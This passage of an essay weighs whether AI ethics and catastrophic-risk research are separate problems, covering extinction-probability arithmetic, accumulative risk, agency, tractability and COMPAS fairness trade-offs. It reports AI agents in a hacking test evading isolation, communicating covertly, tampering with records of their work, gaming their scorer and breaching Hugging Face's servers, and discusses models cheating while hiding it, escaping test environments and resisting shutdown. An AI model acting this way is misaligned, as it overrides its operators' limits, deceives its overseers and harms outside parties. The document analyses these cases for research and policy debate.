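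About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. A single project is unlikely to remove a whole risk, so the table is based on one that lowers the chance by a hundredth of its value, for example from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. The last column uses Nick Bostrom's estimate of at least 10 million billion future lives, which he calls conservative.

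| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected lives the project saves, counting people alive now | Expected lives the project saves, counting future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 80 | 100 million |

Suppose the same money could instead fund a health programme certain to save 10,000 people. If only people alive now count, the extinction project is 80 times better when the chance is 1 in 100 and 125 times worse when it is 1 in a million. The two are equal at about 1 in 8,000. If future people count, the extinction project is better in every row, and would remain so until the chance fell to 1 in 10 billion.

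Nobody can measure which row is correct, because humans have never gone extinct and there is no past rate to calculate from. Every figure is somebody's judgement. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, whose median estimate was 6 per cent this century from any cause. In their own surveys, the median estimate was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese participants.

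The estimates of 5 and 6 per cent are close, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because neither group had anything to check its answer against. The average American answer in one of the samples was 20 per cent, four times the median, because some participants gave very high numbers. The size of the project's effect is just as uncertain, since no instrument could show that a research grant had moved the risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

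Counting future people makes the ranking almost independent of the probability of extinction, but it also implies that a minute chance of an enormous benefit outweighs any certain good, a result philosophers call fanaticism. People who worry about AI do not have to accept fanaticism, because at Ord's estimate, or at the experts' median, the people alive now are enough to put the extinction project well ahead. The argument from severity is therefore fairly secure for someone who believes those estimates, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to count future lives for the argument to work.

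### Certain harms and particular people

Critics reply that present harms are certain. Expected value already accounts for this by discounting uncertain harms according to their probability. The reply therefore has force only where the probability estimate is too unreliable to use in that calculation. That is plausible for a figure like one in a million, which could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing. The certainty of a harm also doesn't guarantee that a remedy will work, although an auditor can at least check whether a change to a hiring tool did.

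Other critics refuse to add up lives across a population because they think justice concerns what particular people can claim, which a total leaves out. On this view, an employer whose software rejects women because they are women owes something to those applicants, and preventing a larger harm to other people does not meet that obligation.

The surveys suggest that many people do not start from an expected-value calculation either. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction on its own, and 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when participants in another study ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median probability of extinction at which people would make it the top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent if they were first asked about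 the death of one city. Neither that question nor a short course in expected-value reasoning changed how they would divide resources between extinction and other issues.

Catastrophic risk still matters on grounds of justice, however. A company that exposes everyone to a 1 per cent chance of death without asking them arguably wrongs each of eight billion people. A factory that stores explosives next to houses wrongs the neighbours in the same way, even if nothing explodes. These claims belong to people alive now, and they do not need to be added together to matter.

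The sum over future lives is harder to defend in these terms, because people who never exist have no claims. Parfit also pointed out that a policy that risks catastrophe in the distant future changes which people are born, so it may not make any particular person worse off. He thought there must still be a moral objection to such policies, but that it needed a new theory of beneficence, which he had failed to find. In the study by Schubert and colleagues, American participants were close to neutral (4.45 on a seven-point scale) on whether the world gets better when a happy person is added to it.

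Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) and question the origins of the whole outlook. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies drive much of the effort to build AGI and descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups, while developers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

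In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan doubts that the label is very informative about the loosely connected beliefs it covers. Another weakness of the argument from ancestry is that several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, yet auditors still use their methods to detect discrimination. Parfit's comparison also does not need transhumanism, and someone can fear for the eight billion people alive now without holding any of the seven views.

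The charge about accountability is more serious. A calculation that includes trillions of future lives can justify almost anything, including building AGI as fast as possible if one believes that AGI leads to utopia. A company could always cite those lives to dismiss the complaints of underpaid data workers. But this is an objection to how people use the calculation, and it applies most strongly to those building AGI. Researchers who want them to slow down use it differently. Whether talk of extinction also draws attention away from present harms is a separate empirical question.

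### Which comes first, or whether they differ

Even if the argument from severity succeeds and preventing extinction should come first, funders would know how to order their spending but not whether they were paying for one kind of work or two.

Parfit thought a nuclear war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people. Yet keeping the peace prevents both, and nobody would found separate fields for them. Some measures, such as shelters and seed stores that let a few people survive, would matter mainly for the last 1 per cent, but they deal with what happens after prevention has failed.

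As with timing, severity separates the problems only if the cause, remedy or method differs too. Researchers cannot learn from a first mistake that kills everyone, so they may need methods that do not rely on trial and error. The cause may also differ. If AI could destroy humanity only through one very capable system seizing control, researchers would learn little about that risk from a biased hiring tool, but Kasirzadeh thinks AI could destroy humanity in another way.

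### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive risk" for the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that makes paperclips. The system acquires computers to help it make paperclips, and the extra computing power makes it better at acquiring more. It resists being switched off because it cannot make paperclips when it is off. With each round, people become less able to intervene, and nothing slows the process.

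Accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. Many AI systems cause the damage, which spreads through particular parts of society before those parts begin to affect one another.

Her illustration is a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm MISTER after the harms in it: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It runs roughly as follows:

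1. Homes, cities and companies come to depend on AI assistants and internet-connected devices.
2. Fake videos and personalised propaganda spread until people can no longer agree on what is true.
3. Criminals take over household devices and use them in attacks on power grids and communication networks.
4. Democratic and authoritarian governments alike expand surveillance, and citizens begin to censor themselves.
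5. Automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Rival blocs split the world economy, and automated trading makes markets less stable.
6. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash in the blackout, and riots follow.
7. Distrust from the earlier years hampers efforts to restore order, and AI errors spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments absorbed in their own crises cannot coordinate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

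The second through fifth steps are larger versions of harms that researchers already study. For example, Kasirzadeh notes that governments in Greece and Poland have used spyware against opponents and activists. The sixth step, a simultaneous attack on three continents, is harder to accept as a small final addition to the earlier damage, because it would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The accumulated damage matters only if it makes fatal an attack that society would otherwise survive.

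The argument is weakest at the end of its seventh step. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 turned from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that the damage is permanent. Connections between countries also helped distribute vaccines.

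The scenario also covers only part of AI ethics. Kasirzadeh lists discrimination among the social risks of AI, but it appears only briefly in the scenario, as discriminatory profiling by surveillance systems. She says that not every social risk has existential implications. A hiring tool that discriminates against women could add to economic resentment, but it would contribute little to any plausible collapse.

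Kasirzadeh concludes that a strict division between social and existential risk is "epistemically unsound". That follows for the harms in her scenario if each step leads to the next. But she proposes different remedies for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risk she proposes central control of advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk she proposes many bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Two risks of equal severity would then need different institutions, so severity is a poor guide to whether they are one problem or two.

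### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim than Kasirzadeh, one that does not require AI's harms to add up to a collapse. They use Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead to nuclear or biological attacks even if the war itself would not end civilisation.

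Their paths start from AI as it was in 2022, without assuming AGI. Rivalry over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers and tempt developers to skip safety work. Feeds that reward false or enraging posts could make people less willing to accept vaccines in a pandemic or act on climate change. AI could help malicious users design pathogens. Companies with more lobbying power could block laws that governments need to address any of these dangers.

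In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account, surveillance could help cause an existential catastrophe without any war or plague, because Ord's definition includes a repressive regime that lasts indefinitely. An AI ethicist and a catastrophic-risk researcher who both study surveillance might therefore be studying the same harm at different scales. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen still tentatively consider surveillance less worrying than rivalry between states, which affects five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram.

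They call such comparisons "speculative at best" because the diagram uses arrows to link causes and effects but doesn't quantify the links. One arrow runs from the emissions of training AI to environmental catastrophe. They cite an estimate that training a single language model emits 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, equivalent to 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That is tiny beside global emissions of tens of billions of tonnes a year, although today's models are much larger and the whole industry emits far more. The diagram doesn't show how much weaker this path is than the one from rivalry between states to nuclear war.

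They also leave out most of AI's benefits. AI may help attackers break into networks and defenders detect them, and it may help people design pathogens and develop vaccines. A risk factor has to raise total risk after harms and benefits are both counted, and the paper does not attempt that calculation.

If the paths are real, they connect the two fields more closely than a shared cause would. Smog and warming can come from the same power station but need different remedies. High blood pressure, by contrast, helps cause strokes, so treating it helps prevent them. Reducing polarisation or an arms race would likewise reduce existential risk, whatever the researchers' reasons for doing the work.

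### What the causal chains need as evidence

Doctors know that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes because trials measured how much strokes fell when patients took drugs that lower it. Claims that present AI could lead to catastrophe would need similar evidence for each step. To show that social media could worsen a pandemic, for example, researchers would have to show that AI ranking changes what people believe beyond the effect of newspapers and politicians, that this change lowers vaccination, and that the drop is large enough to make a manageable outbreak unmanageable. Experiments that alter the feeds of randomly chosen users could test the early steps. Evidence for the last step would have to come from models and past epidemics.

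Small uncertainties about each link compound quickly. If a chain has five links, and each has a 50 per cent chance of holding given the one before, the whole chain holds about 3 per cent of the time. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the whole chain holds about 0.03 per cent of the time. Several chains running at once would raise the total probability, but nobody knows by how much. Accumulative risk therefore has the same difficulty as the expected-value calculation, although its early links can be observed.

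Whether accumulating harms become catastrophic depends mainly on how fast society repairs the damage. Suppose AI adds one unit of damage each year and society repairs a fifth of whatever damage it carries. The damage levels off at five units, however long the harms continue, because a fifth of five is one. Now suppose that distrust cuts repair to a twentieth while AI still adds one unit a year. The damage starts to climb towards twenty units, and if society collapses at ten, it will collapse in about eight years.

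Kasirzadeh argues that accumulating harms weaken society's capacity to correct itself, which in this example means a falling repair rate. She does not measure this effect and leaves the choice of critical thresholds to other work. She says researchers still need ways to track how disruptions interact, early signs that a threshold is near, and computer simulations they can check against history. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. That is fair, since the decisive route has no direct evidence for its final steps either, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer one to the other.

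To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would have to name the thresholds before a crisis. They could choose a few indicators, such as how long power grids take to recover or how many people accept an election result, and say what values would count for or against growing fragility. They could also compare countries that have adopted AI at different speeds, but only roughly, because those countries differ in many other ways. If recovery times stayed flat while AI harms rose, the accumulative argument would be much weaker, though the women whom the hiring tool rejected would still have their claim against the employer.

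## Whether the agency of the system separates them

Agency, unlike timing and severity, concerns the cause of a harm. When a lender's scoring model turns down reliable borrowers, people chose the model, set the cut-off score and can stop using it. In the scenario that most worries catastrophic-risk researchers, the system pursues a harmful goal, and its builders want to stop it but cannot. On this argument, the problems are separate because AI ethics needs ways to hold people to account and catastrophic-risk research needs ways to control machines.

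If that is right, the two problems have different causes and remedies, which a difference in timing or severity alone could not show. But the argument assumes that AI ethics deals with tools and catastrophic-risk research with agents, and that accountability and control are separate tasks.

### What makes one system more of an agent than another

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid drawing a line between agents and everything else. Instead they list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

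- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or its predictions reach far ahead.

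Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and the person would have no say in which papers it used.

None of the four characteristics requires consciousness, which Chan and colleagues leave aside. They also distinguish agency from autonomy, the ability to run for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous but have little agency because they affect only the product in front of them.

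The table applies the four characteristics to three kinds of system. The entries are judgements, and they depend on how people set each system up.

| Characteristic | Credit-scoring model | Chatbot | Coding agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: it returns a score and nothing else | Moderate: the user asks, and the model settles how to answer | High: the user describes a program, and the agent chooses the steps |
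| Directness of impact | Low if a loan officer decides, high if the lender refuses people automatically | Low: a person reads the answer and decides what to do | High if it runs commands without asking for approval |
| Goal-directedness | Moderate: its developers trained it to predict who will default | Moderate: its training favoured answers that people rated highly | High: it keeps trying until the program passes its tests |
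| Long-term planning | Low: it scores applicants one at a time, though it may predict years ahead | Low in a short exchange | High: it plans, tests and corrects its work over hours |

The coding agent has much more agency than the credit-scoring model, but the scoring model has some. People can also change a system's agency without changing the model inside it. A lender can make the scoring model's impact more direct by no longer checking its refusals, and a programmer can make the coding agent's impact less direct by approving every command. A system's agency therefore depends partly on decisions for which people can be held responsible.

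### What AI experts believe about agency

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs that lead experts to give very different estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

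Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Respondents who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls this the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

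| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
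| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three professions hardly differ on whether advanced AI will develop drives of its own, but safety researchers score more than 1.4 points below the others on whether people will always be able to switch it off. On these figures, the professions disagree less about agency than about control.

The figures are rough, however, because the safety researchers' averages come from about ten people at most, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme. The two clusters are also loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so many people must hold a mixture of both views. The survey had no category for AI ethicists, so it cannot show whether the two fields divide along this line.

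Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15 per cent thought we could always turn the AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field gave participants a short text to read, and their opinions hardly changed, which is weak evidence that reading does not explain the gap.

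One respondent rejected the choice between tool and agent. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, they named the belief that it comes from rogue AI, when it could come from slow structural harms such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

### Catastrophes that need no agent

A terrorist who wants to make a pathogen but lacks the expertise might get it from a chatbot that only answers questions. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two sceptics of extinction scenarios make the general point that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage in the hands of governments or criminals. They complain that the debate about autonomous AI has taken time and attention from such misuse.

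Yet misuse is an established part of catastrophic-risk research. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen included AI-designed pathogens among their paths to catastrophe, and none of their paths assumed a system with goals of its own. The distinction between tools and agents therefore divides catastrophic-risk research itself, which covers both people who do terrible things with AI and systems that escape control.

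Remedies for misuse target both people and machines too. Police and public health agencies can act against a bioterrorist much as they did before AI. A developer can also train its chatbot to disobey a user who asks for help with an attack, which requires control over the machine even though it has little agency.

The Breakthrough Journal essay takes this as proof that the idea of misalignment is incoherent, since people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it ignores an instruction not to hack a website. The contradiction disappears if we specify whose intentions we mean, because a chatbot that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants but not what its developer wants. The essay's objection that there is no single human will for AI to serve is stronger. Militaries build autonomous weapons to kill people, so even a rule against killing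 would not satisfy everyone.

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* takes the example of war further, relying on the reporting of Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He wrote in 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. According to Abraham, the army systematically bombed these people at home, usually at night with their families present, and used other automated systems to learn when they had arrived. The Israeli military disputed the reporting and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

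On Abraham's account, the machines had little agency. They produced names and locations, and people decided to bomb the houses. The Nation argues that talk of out-of-control AI helps us avoid thinking about AI that fully obeys its human masters. Better techniques for controlling AI would not have saved the families, because the army already had the control it wanted. The argument from agency places these deaths in AI ethics, because people caused them with a tool, but their scale is closer to that of the disasters catastrophic-risk researchers study.

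### Present harms that come from agents

Some of the systems that AI ethicists already study have a fair amount of agency. Social media companies increasingly choose posts with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that such a system has an incentive to change its users' preferences and beliefs, even if nobody instructs it to, because people whose tastes have shifted may be easier to keep engaged. How to measure this effect on real platforms remains an open problem, so the research is evidence of an incentive more than of a harm.

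The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is much clearer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using about 1,200 agents that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, the agents found a way to communicate, exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, and tampered with records of their own work. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and gained access to several of its servers.

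OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe working at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to TechCentral.ie, they found that the agents had coordinated several projects designed to trick the test's automated scorer. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI warned that without proper safeguards agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

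The agents had all four of Chan's characteristics to a high degree. OpenAI had not told them how to do their tasks, no person approved their actions, they pursued a better test result, and they coordinated the attack over several days. The attack also harmed a company that had no part in the test. An AI ethicist could study the incident as a failure of corporate accountability, and a catastrophic-risk researcher as a small loss of control.

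Richard Seymour rejects this description in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. We can call a regular pattern in its behaviour a "goal" because that helps us predict it, but he says the pattern is not a real cause and so cannot produce further goals such as self-preservation. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) ("Panic makes profits grow") summarises how he applies this argument to Hugging Face. OpenAI had connected the models to tools and relaxed their safety restrictions, so in his view the models were doing what people had set them up to do, not rebelling.

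Leigh Phillips replied a day later in the same magazine, Jacobin, with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He points out that the agents used the web despite explicit instructions not to. He adds that Anthropic and Meta have since admitted that their own models got out of test environments in a similar way.

Seymour is right that the incident does not require anything like a will, but that does not make the agents like thermostats. A thermostat warms a room in the one way its designer chose, whereas the agents had many ways to pursue a better score and settled on some that OpenAI had forbidden. This underspecification makes the agents' behaviour hard to foresee whether or not they have a will. Seymour also stresses that a model does not persist between uses, but the agents left one another messages and files, so the group could carry a plan from one day to the next even if each run started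 afresh.

The Breakthrough Journal essay explains in more detail what "set up" might mean. During training, the models were rewarded for cheating that went unnoticed, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and vast computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, and deliberately switched off its usual commercial safeguards. This account explains the attack without appealing to volition. It also describes the kind of failure that alignment researchers had predicted, in which a system does what its training rewarded instead of what its operators told it to do.

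The essay also observes that every such high-profile incident has involved models in tests meant to push them to their limits, and compares these tests to test flights. That is a good reason not to expect such incidents from a chatbot with its safeguards on. But if a test harms outsiders, the harm is still real, as it would be if a prototype aircraft crashed into someone's house.

### Systems that do not work

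Another objection to the worry about agents is that most AI is not nearly capable enough to be dangerous in this way. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, studied 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of an AI or data-driven product had reportedly caused harm. Some products attempted the impossible, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others were badly engineered, broke down in use, or could not do what their sellers had promised. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims as fraud. Brian Russell, one of the claimants, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

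Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature". They argue that people who fear AI will work too well must assume that it works at all, and that people who worry about misspecified objectives must assume the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective.

They wrote before ChatGPT, and their judgement about timing has held up poorly, since agents can now break into a real company's servers. Their findings about defective products have held up better. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists product functionality problems among the risks from malfunctions. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and that people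 who know less about the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes.

A system that cannot do its task can still be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress, quoted in an article carried by TechCentral.ie, thought that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by giving the models roughly 200 impossible tasks. Raji and colleagues had already put impossible tasks first in their list of failures. A face-reading tool with an impossible task produces worthless scores, which do harm when somebody believes them. The agents at OpenAI could try something else when they could not do their tasks, and they attacked another company. The organisations made similar mistakes, but the agency of OpenAI's system led to a different kind of harm.

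Raji and colleagues criticize AI ethics as well as catastrophic-risk research for assuming that AI systems work. Auditors of hiring tools, for example, usually check whether the tool selects each group at a similar enough rate, but seldom check whether it can identify good employees. Fairness researchers often treat a model's unadjusted output as the best available prediction and then ask how much accuracy would be lost by making it fairer. If the output is worthless, there is no accuracy to trade for fairness. So whether a system does what its makers claim is a question for both fields.

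Chan and colleagues considered whether failures like these would keep more agentic systems off the market. They would have welcomed restrictions, but they expected hype and investment to drive deployment anyway, because companies had kept deploying systems after earlier ones failed.

### Who answers for an agent

Many AI ethicists object to talk of machine agency for a different reason. They think it lets people avoid responsibility. Gebru and her co-authors made this complaint about the pause letter in 2023. The Nation quotes Seymour making a similar one, that "the goals, the purposes embodied in any technology, are human purposes", and that hiding this is always a political act. He also thinks the language flatters the companies that sell AI.

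TechCentral.ie's headline illustrates the worry. It makes "hundreds of agents" the subject and does not mention OpenAI, though the article does. A reader who saw only the headline would not learn that a company had set the tasks and switched off the safeguards.

The little evidence available suggests that readers mostly don't blame machines. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which people read about fictional AI robots and tended to hold the developers morally responsible. Courts and regulators may be easier to mislead than the public, since a company's lawyers have a strong reason to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did.

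Chan and colleagues agree that corporations, developers and regulators should be accountable, but they deny that this makes AI agency a myth. Their reply draws on the law and economics of delegation, where a principal gives a task to an agent who has different information and incentives. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee can act independently. Similarly, a developer can be responsible for an AI agent that it did not fully control.

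If developers were responsible only for what they controlled, the most reckless company would have the best defence. The law in many countries avoids this result for dangerous animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the damage it does, even if they took every care, because they chose to keep an animal that nobody can fully control. Insisting that machines have no agency could help a careless developer, since it encourages people to believe that a system will do only what its makers intended.

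The employment comparison is imperfect because a court can punish an employee as well as the employer, but it cannot usefully punish an AI agent. The whole burden therefore has to fall on people, and there may be many of them. At OpenAI, different people may have designed the training, written the tasks, disabled the safeguards and decided how to monitor the test. Chan and colleagues add that individual blame is not enough when commercial pressure or company culture pushed everyone in the same direction.

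So accountability still applies to AI agents, but it is not a complete remedy. Michigan could have stopped the false accusations by switching off MIDAS, and OpenAI could have kept its safeguards on. In both cases, holding the people in charge liable for the harm would give them a reason to do something they already knew how to do. In the scenario that worries safety researchers, developers do not know how to control the system. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a September post quoted by The Nation that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If he is right, a law that made Anthropic liable for every consequence could persuade it to look harder for a plan, or to stop building, but would not give it a way to control the system.

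The argument from agency is the strongest version of the case for separation, but it depends more on control than on agency. A very agentic system raises the same questions of responsibility as any other dangerous product if its operators can reliably switch it off. If they cannot, it poses a technical problem that AI ethics does not normally study. Field's respondents disagreed most on almost exactly this question.

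Even then, some of the work overlaps. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations when AI agents misbehave. METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Engineers need those answers to prevent another incident, and a judge would need most of them to decide whether the company was negligent.

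Machine-learning experts could tell an inquiry how often Lavender's lists were wrong, but to learn why the army bombed people in their homes, the inquiry would have to read the orders and question the officers who gave them. The Nation calls for both international controls on AI, like those on nuclear weapons, and punishment for people who use AI to commit war crimes, and neither measure would replace the other.

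## Whether technical tractability separates them

The two problems may also differ in whether tools exist to solve them. An employer that finds its hiring software biased can adjust it or stop using it, but nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than its operators. Evan Hubinger has acknowledged that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If tools exist for one problem and not the other, the two fields need different research.

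### Christiano and Casper on near-term uses

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, drew a related distinction in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), soon after ChatGPT's release. On his narrow definition of alignment, a system that tries to do what its designer wants but gets a fact wrong is still aligned. People can care about alignment for many reasons. His main one is that without it AI is reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, and he puts the total risk at around 10 to 20 per cent.

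Christiano thinks that current models also have the problem. ChatGPT invented facts and defended them when users objected, and models said offensive things their makers did not want them to say. He considers such failures useful for testing alignment techniques. But he worried that companies were using those techniques to make extremely cautious chatbots, and that people irritated by these chatbots would come to think of alignment as "making AI systems inoffensive". They might then turn against the whole field, including the work meant to prevent extinction.

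In his view, alignment lets a developer choose whether its model writes sexual content or comments on politics. He thinks that choice belongs to developers, customers and legislators, and as an alignment researcher he takes no side. He wants to influence only the decision whether to deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

The post distinguishes a technique from its uses, which makes the case for separating AI ethics from catastrophic-risk research weaker than its title suggests. If the same training methods stop a chatbot from lying today and a more powerful system from lying later, the two problems share a method.

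Stephen Casper, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), built his reply on this point. He accepted the warning about backlash but denied that existential safety is separate from near-term applications. He argued that safe self-driving cars would require better ways to notice and handle unusual situations. Good recommender systems would have to work out what people really want rather than what they click on. Laws on discriminatory AI would define harm and give victims a means of redress, and the bureaucracy needed to enforce them would also slow the release of dangerous systems, which he counted as an advantage. He found it very hard to imagine a society handling all this well without developing tools and laws it could reuse when the stakes were higher.

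Casper added that present harms matter in themselves, regardless of what we can learn from them about extinction. He also thought safety researchers caused more backlash by ignoring these harms than companies did with inoffensive chatbots.

Christiano agreed with most of this, and said that some near-term applications could plausibly be a top priority for people who want to do good. But he did not want readers to judge his research as if it were meant for them. His example was anomaly detection, which can mean very different things. Engineers who build self-driving cars want to know when the car meets something unlike its training data. Christiano was worried about a model that recognises a test and behaves differently once it believes it can act freely, and about a model that has learned to report what a human would say instead of what is true. With a car, engineers can usually check the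 answer against the road. He thought the regulations would differ greatly too, although governments might be able to repurpose some of them.

Casper was not persuaded. He reasoned that a misaligned model has a bug, because some inputs make it do harm, and he could not think of a tool that would find well-hidden bugs of this kind and no others. Another participant suggested a lie detector, since a self-driving car that crashes is not hiding an ability to drive well. Casper replied that this lie detector compared a model's internal activity on contrasting inputs, and that engineers could use the same method to look for other things.

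Both could be right about different parts of the same tool. Better general methods for reading a model's internal activity would help with cars, but improvements that depend on the model representing truth would not. Researchers could test a detector built for one purpose on the other to see how much carries over, though the two fields seldom share even their work on robustness.

### A choice that engineering cannot remove

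People often simplify the difference in tractability by saying that ethics problems are technically easy but involve disputed values, whereas everyone agrees that catastrophe would be bad but nobody has the technique to prevent it. Criminal justice is a good test of the claim about ethics.

COMPAS is a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at similar rates, so the score meant the same thing for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that one followed from the other.

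The proof needs four quantities:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who reoffend and whom the tool misses.

For example, a tool might have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 70 per cent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40 per cent in a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50 per cent.

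1. The group contains 500 people who will reoffend. The tool misses 40 per cent of them and flags the other 300.
2. Those 300 make up 70 per cent of everyone flagged, so the tool flags about 429 people in total, and about 129 of them wrongly.
3. The 129 come from the 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 25.7 per cent.

In symbols, the same steps give Chouldechova's identity:

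FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a second group has a base rate of 30 per cent and the same PPV and FNR, the tool flags 180 of the 300 people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 77 of the 700 who will not, a false-positive rate of 11.0 per cent. The tool treats the two groups equally by PPV and FNR, yet people in the first group who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in the second.

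A court could instead require equal false-positive rates, but then another measure has to differ between the groups. The table uses the second group's figures as the common standard.

| What the court makes equal | What then differs | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV (70%) and FNR (40%) | False-positive rate | 25.7% | 11.0% |
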